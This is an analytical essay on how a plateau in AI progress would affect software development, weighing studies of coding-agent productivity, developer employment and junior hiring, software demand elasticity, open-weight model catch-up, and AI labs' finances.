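The underlying idea is 40 years old. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is working out the precise, interlocking concepts that a program has to embody. Brooks described this hard part as "deciding what to say, not saying it". The accidental difficulty is expressing those concepts in a form that a machine can run.

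Brooks supported this with simple arithmetic. If a share a of all effort goes into accidental difficulties, removing them completely multiplies productivity by

1 / (1 − a)

Eliminating accidental work could produce a tenfold gain only if it took up at least nine-tenths of the effort, and Brooks doubted that it did. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Eliminating that time would make them between 1.1 and 2.6 times as productive, well short of tenfold, although a 2.6-fold gain would still be valuable to a company.

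Brooks also explained that the essential part is so hard because software has to conform to arbitrary rules set by other people and institutions, and because customers keep changing what they need. Clients usually don't know what they want, and he thought they couldn't fully specify a modern program before trying some versions of it.

But Brooks was predicting productivity over the next ten years, and he did not argue that only people could ever do the essential work. An "essential" difficulty belongs to the software itself, whether a person or a machine has to deal with it. The AI he considered was mostly expert systems, which he hoped might advise programmers on testing. He counted design and testing as essential work, and coding agents now do much of both. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves put design in the layer that AI has squeezed.

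### Earlier promises of programming without programmers

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a long record of failed predictions. FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL all raised hopes that ordinary people would soon do their own programming. They write that "it never happened" because the barrier was judgment, not the grammar of programming languages.

The original promises were more modest. IBM's preliminary report on FORTRAN (1954) said the system "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". IBM used "coding" to mean translating a worked-out solution into machine instructions. It did not promise to remove "analysis and programming", which it listed as a separate cost of less than 25 cents of every dollar spent on solving a problem by computer. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) described letting the computer "code problems for itself".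 Grace Hopper, whose ideas shaped COBOL, wanted non-programmers to be able to understand programs, according to SHARE's *60 Trips Around the Sun…*.

IBM was largely right about coding in the narrow sense of writing machine instructions by hand. According to Brooks, most observers credited languages like FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Few people write machine instructions by hand today, and programmers moved on to the work that was left.

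The claim that software can never be made without programmers is also too strong. Brooks noted in 1986 that office workers were routinely using spreadsheets and simple databases for jobs that would once have required a custom COBOL program. The programming profession grew despite these tools.

The blogger fffej makes a similar argument from wages in *Software Engineering is dead (again)*. Offshore programmers have been far cheaper than Western ones since the 1990s, so if producing code were the hard part, companies would have moved nearly all programming abroad long ago. This is decent evidence about the past, but an offshore team may need days to correct a misunderstanding that an agent might correct in minutes. None of the earlier tools could read a vague request, propose a design and test the result, so their history is weak evidence about a tool that can.

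### From lines of code to releases

The best evidence for the sandwich comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code. It covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents work while a developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and return finished changes.

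Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's records and public traces of agents' work to date each developer's first use of a tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They compared changes in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added together |
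|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 10% | 20% | not applicable | about 30% |

Narayanan and Kapoor summarise this as an eightfold increase in code and 30% more releases, but that mixes two estimates. Interactive agents alone increased code eightfold and releases by 20%. All the tools together increased lines of code 17-fold and releases by 30%. The gap between the growth in code and the growth in releases is therefore wider than the essay suggests.

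To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues use a formula much like the one for research labour and compute. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage. The next stage's output then rises by a factor of

(θ · A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

where θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ says how easily that output can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at 0.75 and ρ at −3, so extra code is a very poor substitute for the work of reviewing and combining it. With these values, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. After five such stages, releases would rise by about 9%.

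Yet interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. The model is crude and its inputs are uncertain, but this is most likely because agents also help with the stages after writing code. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, which rose more than the model predicted. They think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI improves. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks", which people do because AI is not good at them. Better models could therefore remove some of what holds releases back.

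The estimates cover only public code, so they miss most of the software that companies write for their own use. They also average the percentage gains of individual developers, and the least active gained most. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by 62% in the most active quarter. Releases are also an imprecise measure, since one may contain a single new feature or fifty. A team that releases monthly on a fixed schedule would show no increase, however much AI helped it.

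App stores offer a rough check on whether more code means more useful software. Between 2023 and early 2025, developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month, and by April 2026 they were releasing about 100,000. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may never have found them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that consumer apps compete for limited attention, whereas business software has much more room to grow.

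### How much of agents' code developers keep

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and open-source developers who had agreed to let a tool called Entire record their work. They replayed every edit in sequence to trace which of an agent's lines ended up in the developer's commits.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the first version of the data, from April 2026, in which 44% of the code that agents produced survived. By September the figure was 59%. They also cite a finding that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of commits written by people. In the September data, an automatic scanner found 3.8 times as many flaws in the agents' commits as in people's. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the sample, which grew from 205 projects to 707. Better agents probably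 account for some of it too, so neither the survival rate nor the security gap is a fixed feature of AI.

Developers still supervise closely. They corrected, rejected or interrupted Claude Code's work after half of their prompts, and did so about as often whether or not they wrote any code themselves. This fits the sandwich well, because people who had handed over all the execution were still checking it.

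The reasons for the corrections fit Brooks's account less well. If it explained most of them, developers would often discover halfway through that they wanted something else, but an AI classifier found that they changed their goal in at most 8% of sessions. More often, they seem to have had something in mind that the agent got wrong or had not asked about. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and a better model could learn to ask more often.

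Baumann and colleagues warn that their volunteers are early adopters, and that 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes Entire. The data usually don't include sessions that a developer gave up on without saving anything, so agents probably look more successful than they were.

Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had adopted the tools by December 2025, using activity records that end in March 2026. Use of agents has grown greatly since. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but warns that this does not show how much more usable software people got. Demirer and colleagues' finding of 30% more releases is best read as applying to the agents of 2025 and early 2026.

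One company's recent experience suggests that the pattern continues. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a product that began as about 241,000 lines of code built with an AI agent. Many of its defects appeared only with real data and a full workload. Now an engineer writes a short specification, the agent writes code to meet it, and the change is released under the engineer's name. Five developers work on the product, and the company released 232 new versions in 126 days.

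### Whether AI could specify and check software

AI can already help check that a program meets its specification, by writing tests and reviewing code. Brooks pointed out that even a perfect proof of this would not show that the specification was right.

Specifications often leave out things that a good engineer would add without being told. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites an analysis of 2,303 instruction files for agents, which found that developers often explained how to build the software but much more rarely set requirements for security or performance. Such gaps may help explain the security flaws in agents' code. But adding the usual security requirements is a skill that doesn't obviously require a person.

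People misread requests as well. The blogger fffej once asked a colleague to put a case study on the web, and the colleague published the email itself as a downloadable file. People usually fix such mistakes by asking a question or trying again, and agents have made trying again quick and easy. Brooks recommended building quick prototypes so that clients could find out what they wanted. With a capable agent, the owner of a small hotel could try ten versions of a booking system in an afternoon without hiring anyone.

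The hotel owner would still be deciding what to build. Software needs customers because somebody has to want it, but that isn't a reason it needs software engineers. Elevator passengers, for example, still choose the floor, but they no longer need an operator. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, elevator operator was the only one of 270 jobs in the 1950 US census that automation eliminated.

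Narayanan and Kapoor would bet against the hotel owner, because making good decisions about software and answering for them takes skilled judgment. For now they have a point, since engineers can already find themselves helping co-workers whose AI-built software is incomplete, according to Scientific American. But AI might come to supply the judgment too. A critic's post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to. Such an AI could presumably make software decisions too, such as choosing a database for a hotel.

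Claims about what AI cannot know have tended to become outdated. In CACM's *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, the engineer Siddhartha Rai argued that even a simple sorting program needs someone to tell the AI which records to sort and where the data are. He sensibly limited this claim to "at least in the short term", and agents can now often find this information by reading the company's files.

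### Whether accountability requires many engineers or a few

If AI could specify and check software well, the case for human engineers would rest mainly on accountability. That is a good reason to keep somebody in charge, but it does not say how many people a company needs. The model that Demirer and colleagues use helps to separate the two. In it, the useful output of AI at each stage is

min(a, φh)

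where a is what the AI produces, h is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ is how much they can review in an hour. Work that nobody has reviewed counts for nothing, so people are always necessary unless φ becomes infinite. But the number of people needed for a given amount of work falls as φ rises.

Suppose a company has 100 engineers who each spend six hours a day reviewing changes, and each review takes half an hour. Each engineer can approve 12 changes a day, for a total of 1,200. If better tests and clearer explanations cut each review to three minutes, ten engineers could approve the same 1,200. A person would still be responsible for every change, but the company would need 90% fewer reviewers unless customers wanted much more software.

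Reviewing is not nearly that easy today. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the developer Simon Willison, who is mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from supervising agents. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison supports their claim that someone has to stay in control, but a crane also lets one operator do the work of many people.

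The law could require more people than that. A rule that a qualified engineer must read every line would protect many jobs but make software more expensive. Under liability, a company that has to pay for its failures can instead choose the cheapest way to avoid them, which might be another AI reviewer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software as a sector with very few regulatory barriers, so accountability may protect few jobs outside places like banks and hospitals.

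### What continued employment would say about a plateau

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies will employ developers whether or not AI keeps improving, so large development teams in 2032 would not be evidence for or against a plateau. The same applies to 2026, when most developers still have jobs and models are improving quickly.

If they are wrong, and AI can learn to specify, check and take over the rest of the work, people would still be needed in the long run only if AI hit a plateau. Large teams in 2032 would then be evidence of a plateau, though slow adoption by companies could also explain them for some years.

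The evidence so far fits something in between. People do much of the deciding and checking, partly because AI is still bad at it and partly because companies want someone to be responsible. Better models would weaken the first reason but not the second, which might require only a few engineers. A plateau would therefore matter to developers even if software always needs some people, because the time needed to check an agent's work would fall more slowly. That time is also a better sign of a plateau than the number of developers. If engineers can safely approve changes faster every year because agents make fewer mistakes, AI is still improving, even if all those engineers keep their jobs.

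## What a plateau would do to developers' jobs and pay

In the United States, AI seems to have slowed the growth of developers' employment without reversing it, and people looking for a first job have lost the most. This situation would still change during a plateau, because many companies have yet to adopt existing tools and some may have held back hiring because they expect better ones.

### Employment is growing more slowly

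*AI and Coder Employment*, by two Federal Reserve economists (Crane and Soto, 2026), covers about 5.7 million people whose jobs involve a lot of programming, a broader group than software developers. The number of these jobs was growing by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and has grown by only about 1% a year since.

Weak industries could explain some of this. If a software publisher shrinks by a tenth and loses programmers and accountants in equal proportion, the cause is probably its business and not AI. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would have been if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant. Compared with that benchmark, growth in coder employment slowed by about 3.2 percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release. Over three years this adds up to roughly 500,000 missing jobs, though most of the people who would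 have held them probably found other work.

Crane and Soto warn against attributing the whole slowdown to AI. A US tax change in 2022 made software development more expensive by forcing companies to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over several years. A statistical test for sudden changes detected one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. When Crane and Soto made their group of coding jobs a quarter smaller or larger, about half of the estimates lost statistical significance. They found no sudden change in coders' average pay, but a shift towards more experienced workers could hide a fall.

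Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, is more optimistic. The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades, but total software output grew even faster.

The two findings are compatible, because employment can reach a record and still be lower than it would have been without AI. Bessen's report does not estimate employment without AI, so it is good evidence against a collapse but little evidence for or against a slowdown.

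### Fewer first jobs

The best evidence that AI itself reduced hiring comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which studied 5,414 multinational companies that employ 38% of US programmers. All of them already used GitHub to manage their code when GitHub launched its AI assistant, Copilot, for large companies in January 2023. Such companies prefer to buy software at scheduled contract reviews, when their lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers are already meeting. They had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so some adopted it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

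A year after its review, a company was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a company still waiting for its review, and it hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Raymond and Dillon estimate from such differences that Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% at the companies that adopted it because of a review. The 95% range is wide, from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Companies hired as many experienced engineers as before, but chose people with about 1.3 years more experience.

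These results run to June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, so they may understate the effect of today's agents. They also cover only large companies, and people those companies turned away may have found work at smaller ones. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to the wider economy.

National data show a similar pattern by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

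But young workers have fallen behind like this before. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young workers with older ones, both in industries exposed to AI and in others. By their measure, young people's employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16% relative to the other groups. It fell by about 15% in the same industries after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession. The one notable difference is that older workers in these industries also lost jobs after the earlier recessions, whereas recently their employment has held up. That is consistent with AI reducing beginners' employment, but it is weak evidence by itself.

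*Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an analysis of US job advertisements that shows how the demand for experience has changed. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a non-profit that promotes computing education, carried out the analysis.

| US software-developer postings | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
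|---|---|---|
| Share asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Share asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |
| Advertised pay, entry level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 |

Senior pay rose by 26% and entry-level pay by 20%, so beginners who get a job have not had to accept lower salaries. Entry-level pay may have risen simply because employers are advertising harder jobs. Many beginners find no job. In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) write that unemployment among recent computing graduates is about 7.1%, partly because so many students chose the subject during the boom.

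### Layoffs blamed on AI

Technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and sceptics quoted by Lichtenberg think some executives would rather cite AI than admit it. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the Burning Glass study, told Lichtenberg there was "definitely some truth" to this. But Rao doubted that overhiring could explain such a large fall in entry-level hiring, because hiring has also fallen for paralegals and marketing assistants.

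Raymond and Dillon found no detectable increase in people leaving companies that adopted Copilot, though an increase would be expected if AI were causing many layoffs. Their test is not very sensitive, because a review led only one company in five to adopt the tool, so a large rise in departures at those companies could go unnoticed among the rest. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, likewise found that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell mainly because fewer of them were entering those jobs.

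AI probably did not cause most of the layoffs that companies had blamed on it by mid-2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, and there is less evidence for 2026.

### How companies would adjust

If frontier models stopped improving tomorrow, companies would still take years to adjust. By mid-2025, two and a half years after Copilot's launch, 62% of the companies that Raymond and Dillon studied had adopted it. The others, and many smaller companies, would adopt existing tools during a plateau, and their junior hiring would probably fall too.

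In a plateau, hiring could recover at companies that had already adopted AI. Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, loses 15% of them each year and normally hires 150 replacements. AI lets it manage with 900, so it cuts hiring to 100 a year. The team shrinks to 900 after a little over two years, and the company must then hire 135 people a year to replace those who leave. While AI keeps improving, the company keeps lowering its target team size and hiring stays low. In a plateau the target would stop falling and hiring would return to 90% of its old level, although the team would remain smaller.

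Companies that had cut too far would have to hire even more. Suppose a company could manage with 85 of its 100 developers using today's tools, but shrank to 70 because it expected better tools within a year. It would be 15 short. It would not realize this at once, because the first months of a plateau would look like an ordinary gap between models, and managers might wait another year for a better one before giving up.

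Crane and Soto point out that companies may freeze hiring before AI makes anyone more productive, and a rough calculation suggests that some have. According to Bessen, annual growth in output per developer rose by about two percentage points after 2022. That could have slowed employment growth by at most about two points a year, and only if customers wanted no extra software as a result. Crane and Soto estimate that employment growth slowed by more than three. Their group of coders is broader than Bessen's group of developers, so the comparison is loose, and the tax change may account for some of the difference. But if expectations about AI explain even one point a year, companies have left unfilled more than 150,000 jobs that they might want to fill in a plateau.

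Rehiring would probably raise pay, especially for experienced developers, because companies could not train more of them quickly. Employees who stayed in their jobs would benefit too, since they would have more outside offers to bargain with. Raymond and Dillon note that when companies hire less, their existing staff get fewer such offers and so have less bargaining power.

A plateau would also make learning to use AI more worthwhile. If a developer spends 200 hours learning to work with a particular agent and saves four hours a week afterwards, it takes 50 weeks to recover the time. The developer loses time overall if a new model makes the method obsolete after six months, but saves much more than 200 hours if the method lasts five years. Employers and universities would have the same reason to teach methods that they now expect to go out of date. Recent graduates might lose a small advantage,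 because learning new tools quickly would matter less.

### What today's models could add

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated how much its existing models could raise productivity if they never improved. It used its model Claude to estimate, for 100,000 conversations, how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. The average time saving was about 80%. Anthropic then weighted the savings by the share of US wages that goes to each kind of work, and assumed the whole economy would adopt AI over ten years.

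The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, with software development among the largest contributors. After ten years, an hour of work would produce about 20% more than otherwise. To check Claude's judgment, Anthropic had it estimate the length of 1,000 real software tasks from their titles and descriptions. The correlation between its ranking of the tasks and their actual order was 0.44, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, though neither was very accurate.

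The estimate left out failed tasks and the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's answers after a conversation ends. When Anthropic allowed for failures in January 2026, the gain fell to 1.2 percentage points a year for its chatbot and 1.0 for the service that businesses build into their own software, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). Over ten years, that adds up to between 10% and 13%.

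Models have improved a lot since then, so a plateau that began now would leave companies with better tools than Anthropic assumed. But it is optimistic to expect the whole economy to adopt AI within ten years. Developers' output should rise more than the average worker's because they use AI more. Bessen cites case studies in which AI raised developers' output by 30%, 50% or more.

### How much more software customers would buy

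If developers produce more, the number of jobs depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose output per developer rises by 30% and prices fall to match, which means a fall of 23%. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent, customers will buy 1.3^ε times as much software. Each developer makes 1.3 times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

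1.3^ε / 1.3 = 1.3^(ε − 1)

The table also shows what would happen if output per developer doubled.

| Elasticity | Jobs if output per developer rises 30% | Jobs if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23% | −50% |
| 0.5 | −12% | −29% |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +14% | +41% |
| 2 | +30% | +100% |

The elasticity is hard to measure. Crane and Soto say it is not clear in advance whether demand for coding is elastic enough to protect jobs. Bessen calls it elastic but gives no number, though Bessen's figures allow a rough estimate. They show software output growing by about 9.3% a year. If cheaper software explains all of that growth, and prices fell as fast as productivity rose, the elasticity is about 1.5 using productivity growth since 2022, or 2.1 using the average since 2003.

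Both numbers are probably too high, because companies also bought more software as they grew, moved their business online and wrote apps for phones. If purchases would have risen by 3% to 5% a year even at constant prices, the elasticity is only about 1. The historical record therefore makes a large fall in jobs look unlikely, but it does not show that productivity gains create jobs.

Prices may also fall by less than the formula assumes. If developers account for half the cost of software and other costs stay the same, a 30% rise in their output lowers the price by only 12%. Even with an elasticity of 2, employment would then fall by about 2% instead of rising by 30%. Prices would also fall by less if companies kept the savings as profit.

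A plateau would help developers by giving demand for software time to catch up with productivity. A company can use AI to write the same software with fewer people within a year or two, but customers need longer to think of new uses for cheap software. If the elasticity of demand were 0.5 at first and 1.5 after several years, a 30% productivity gain would cut jobs by 12% and later leave them 14% above the starting point. If AI kept improving, each new gain could remove jobs before demand had caught up with the last one.

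A plateau would still not always be better for developers. If demand for software is elastic, further productivity gains create jobs for as long as software needs people. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by 41% if AI doubles output per developer, but by only 14% if the gain in output stops at 30%. Developers would gain most from a plateau if demand is inelastic, or if AI would otherwise have come to do the whole job.

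Demand can also stop responding to lower prices. Bessen gives the example of cloth, where automation lowered prices and created jobs for more than a century. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts no longer increased sales much. Software could reach that point too, though companies' long lists of unfinished projects suggest that it hasn't yet.

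### Who would train the next senior engineers

Junior developers become senior ones by doing the simple work that AI now does. If companies stop hiring them and AI then plateaus, the industry could run short of senior engineers it still needs. *Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026) describes an early example in South Korea. Large companies there used to recruit new engineers in yearly cohorts, but leading technology companies have stopped and now look for people with experience. Postings for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of them were for beginners. The paper adds that it is hard to show AI caused this.

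No single company has much reason to solve the problem, because competitors can hire away the people it trains. Juniors who do get jobs may also learn less. Rao told Lichtenberg that pressure to use AI as much as possible could stop beginners from developing skills at work. In an interview study, *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), one developer worried that people who rely on AI to understand a business won't be able to fix the AI's mistakes, or even explain to it what is wrong.

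The shortage would develop slowly, however. Suppose there are 100 senior engineers, 5% leave each year, and juniors hired seven years earlier replace them. If junior hiring falls by 40% everywhere and never recovers, the number of seniors stays the same for seven years, because people hired before the fall are still moving up. After ten years there are about 94 seniors, and after 15 years about 87. A 40% fall everywhere is a harsh assumption, since the estimate is for large companies that adopted Copilot and not for the whole industry.

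Even a small shortage could be expensive if demand for senior engineers were rising, as the job postings suggest. It could also arrive early in a plateau. Junior hiring began to weaken around 2023, so the shortage of seniors would begin around 2030, three years into a plateau that began in 2027.

The market will probably correct some of this. Beginners can learn elsewhere, and Hollingsworth and Forster report that more graduates now find work at smaller businesses that want help with AI. Raymond and Dillon estimate that at companies that adopted Copilot, the share of junior technical hires going into coding-heavy jobs fell from 72% to 52%. The other hires went into work such as infrastructure and security, where people also learn how software fails, and some of them could move into software engineering later.

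Past downturns are also reassuring. Young workers in exposed industries fell behind by similar amounts after 2001 and 2008, yet coding employment was growing by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT. But employers wanted beginners again once those downturns ended. A company that can give simple tasks to an AI agent may not want beginners even in a boom.

A plateau would restore part of the incentive to train junior developers. While AI is improving quickly, a company can reasonably bet that it won't need a new senior engineer in seven years. Once progress has stopped for a year or two, that bet looks much worse, and rising senior pay makes training cheaper by comparison. New hires would still need years to become senior, so the risk of a shortage of senior engineers is greatest if companies are slow to recognise the plateau.

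### Two slow futures with different job markets

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* contains two scenarios in which AI has the same abilities but very different effects on jobs. In both, progress slows after 2028. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at software engineering, but it still struggles with open-ended work and occasionally needs people to step in.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
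|---|---|---|
| Why progress slows | Limits on compute, data and current methods | Conflict disrupts the supply of compute |
| Adoption (1 to 5) | 1 | 3 |
| Job displacement (1 to 5) | 1 | 3 |
| Effect on staff | Fewer junior hires and some lost junior jobs | Layoffs of juniors and some middle managers in the most exposed sectors |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ mainly in how companies use AI. In Slow Burn, legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition make companies reluctant to let AI act alone. In Open Frontier, cheap open-weight models are almost as good as the best closed ones. Businesses can adapt them to their needs at little cost, and they often give them a lot of autonomy.

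The scenarios' creators assumed these scores to test policies, so the scores don't show which outcome is likelier. But they fit the evidence on hiring, which has depended on decisions about adopting AI as well as on AI's abilities. Slow Burn is closer to what has happened so far, with fewer openings for beginners and little sign of mass layoffs. Even in that scenario, software engineering is among the fields that lose most, and people who lose their jobs often take large pay cuts when they change careers.

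## What a plateau would do to the market for AI coding tools

Companies with the best models now earn most of the money in AI coding tools, and they keep their lead by releasing better models every few months. If they could no longer do that, cheaper models would catch up, and the leaders would have to compete on price and on the rest of the product.

### Who sells coding tools in late 2026

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, 7.7 times as much as in 2025 (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took $24 billion of this, up from about $1 billion. Independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition, which mostly build their tools on models that others have trained, took the other $10.1 billion. Their sales nearly tripled, but these figures imply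 that their share of the market fell from almost 80% to 30%.

Menlo invests in Anthropic, and other measures give different results. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of agents' visible output on public GitHub to Claude Code, but it counts different agents' work in different units. A survey by the investment firm a16z found that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding tool in large companies. These findings can all be true, because a company may give every developer a cheap Copilot subscription and still spend most of its budget on a few teams' heavy use of Claude Code.

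Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. Rojas argues that leaving is harder in practice, because engineering teams build their tests and review procedures around one model.

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that customers respond to better models. Claude Code grew by only 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew by 20.8%, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from about 150% to 45%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown partly on models that compared badly with rivals' at the time. Still, growth of 45% in three months suggests that Anthropic was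 not losing its customers, and many businesses seem to add suppliers instead of replacing them. In a survey of about 500 businesses reported by SaaStr, the share using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in a year, while OpenAI's share fell only from 62% in September 2025 to 56% in March 2026.

### How soon cheaper models would catch up

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private, since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measured a lag of almost ten months in December 2024 and 3.4 months for the best open-weight model in mid-2026.

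These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model would handle a company's own code.

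If closed models stopped improving tomorrow and open-weight models kept their current pace, the open-weight models would catch up in three to ten months. That is soon enough to matter in a plateau that lasts for years. Whatever stopped the closed models might slow the open-weight ones too, but their developers would at least know that the level they were aiming for was possible.

Open-weight developers might also stop publishing their best models once they could charge for them. Closed models could keep a small advantage by learning from their users' feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes this as an area that closed developers can dominate. In a strict plateau the advantage would have to stay small, because a growing one would mean the best models were still improving.

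### How far prices could fall

When a rival model catches up with a leading one, buyers can get similar performance for much less. In a February 2026 comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on a common test of fixing real software bugs, and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2%. MiniMax M2.5 cost between a tenth and a twentieth as much to use, according to the website Brain Drip.

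Yet customers stayed with Anthropic. Huxiu reports that Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to over $14 billion in June. One likely reason is that models with similar scores on a public test still differed in quality. Another is that Anthropic kept releasing better models. Interconnects describes a market in which many people pay for the most intelligent model, costs drop sharply once an open-weight model can do a given task, and the best closed models then make more valuable tasks possible. In a plateau, the best closed models would stop making more valuable tasks possible, and customers would have much less reason to keep paying ten times as much.

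The comparison shows how far apart two sellers' prices can be, but not how fast prices fall. A more useful figure for a long plateau comes from Genewein and colleagues, who estimate that computing costs would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar to run today would cost 25 cents after one year and about six cents after two. Customers would get most of this saving only if several suppliers competed.

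Suppliers with equally good models would have to win customers in other ways. They could connect agents to a company's databases and approval systems, guarantee that the service stays up, or accept liability for security flaws. Microsoft would start with an advantage, since it already sells software to most large companies, and 65% of the businesses in a16z's survey preferred established suppliers when they had the choice. Independent toolmakers would gain too. They now buy models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also compete with them, but in a plateau they could switch to an open-weight model without making their products worse.

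### Whether model makers would profit

Some people expect a plateau to ruin the companies that train frontier models, because cheap rivals would force prices down before the companies earned back their investment. Others expect these companies to become very profitable, because they could stop paying for ever larger training runs. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 before the company's initial public offering, makes it possible to compare the two predictions.

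In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research and development of future models, according to Kahn. The margin after the cost of serving customers was 85%, which Palazzolo emphasizes in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO* that, even with training costs included, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, or 8% of revenue.

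OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look much worse. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But that was before the boom of 2026, when OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

The following example uses an imaginary company whose costs are in roughly the same proportions as Anthropic's and whose revenue before the plateau is set at 100.

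| What happens | Revenue | Serving customers | Research and training | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plateau | 100 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 10 |
| Prices hold, research is cut | 100 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Prices halve, research is cut | 50 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Prices halve, use doubles, research is cut | 100 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Prices halve, research costs stay the same | 50 | 15 | 60 | 15 | −40 |
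| Prices fall by 90%, use rises fivefold, research is cut | 50 | 75 | 20 | 15 | −60 |

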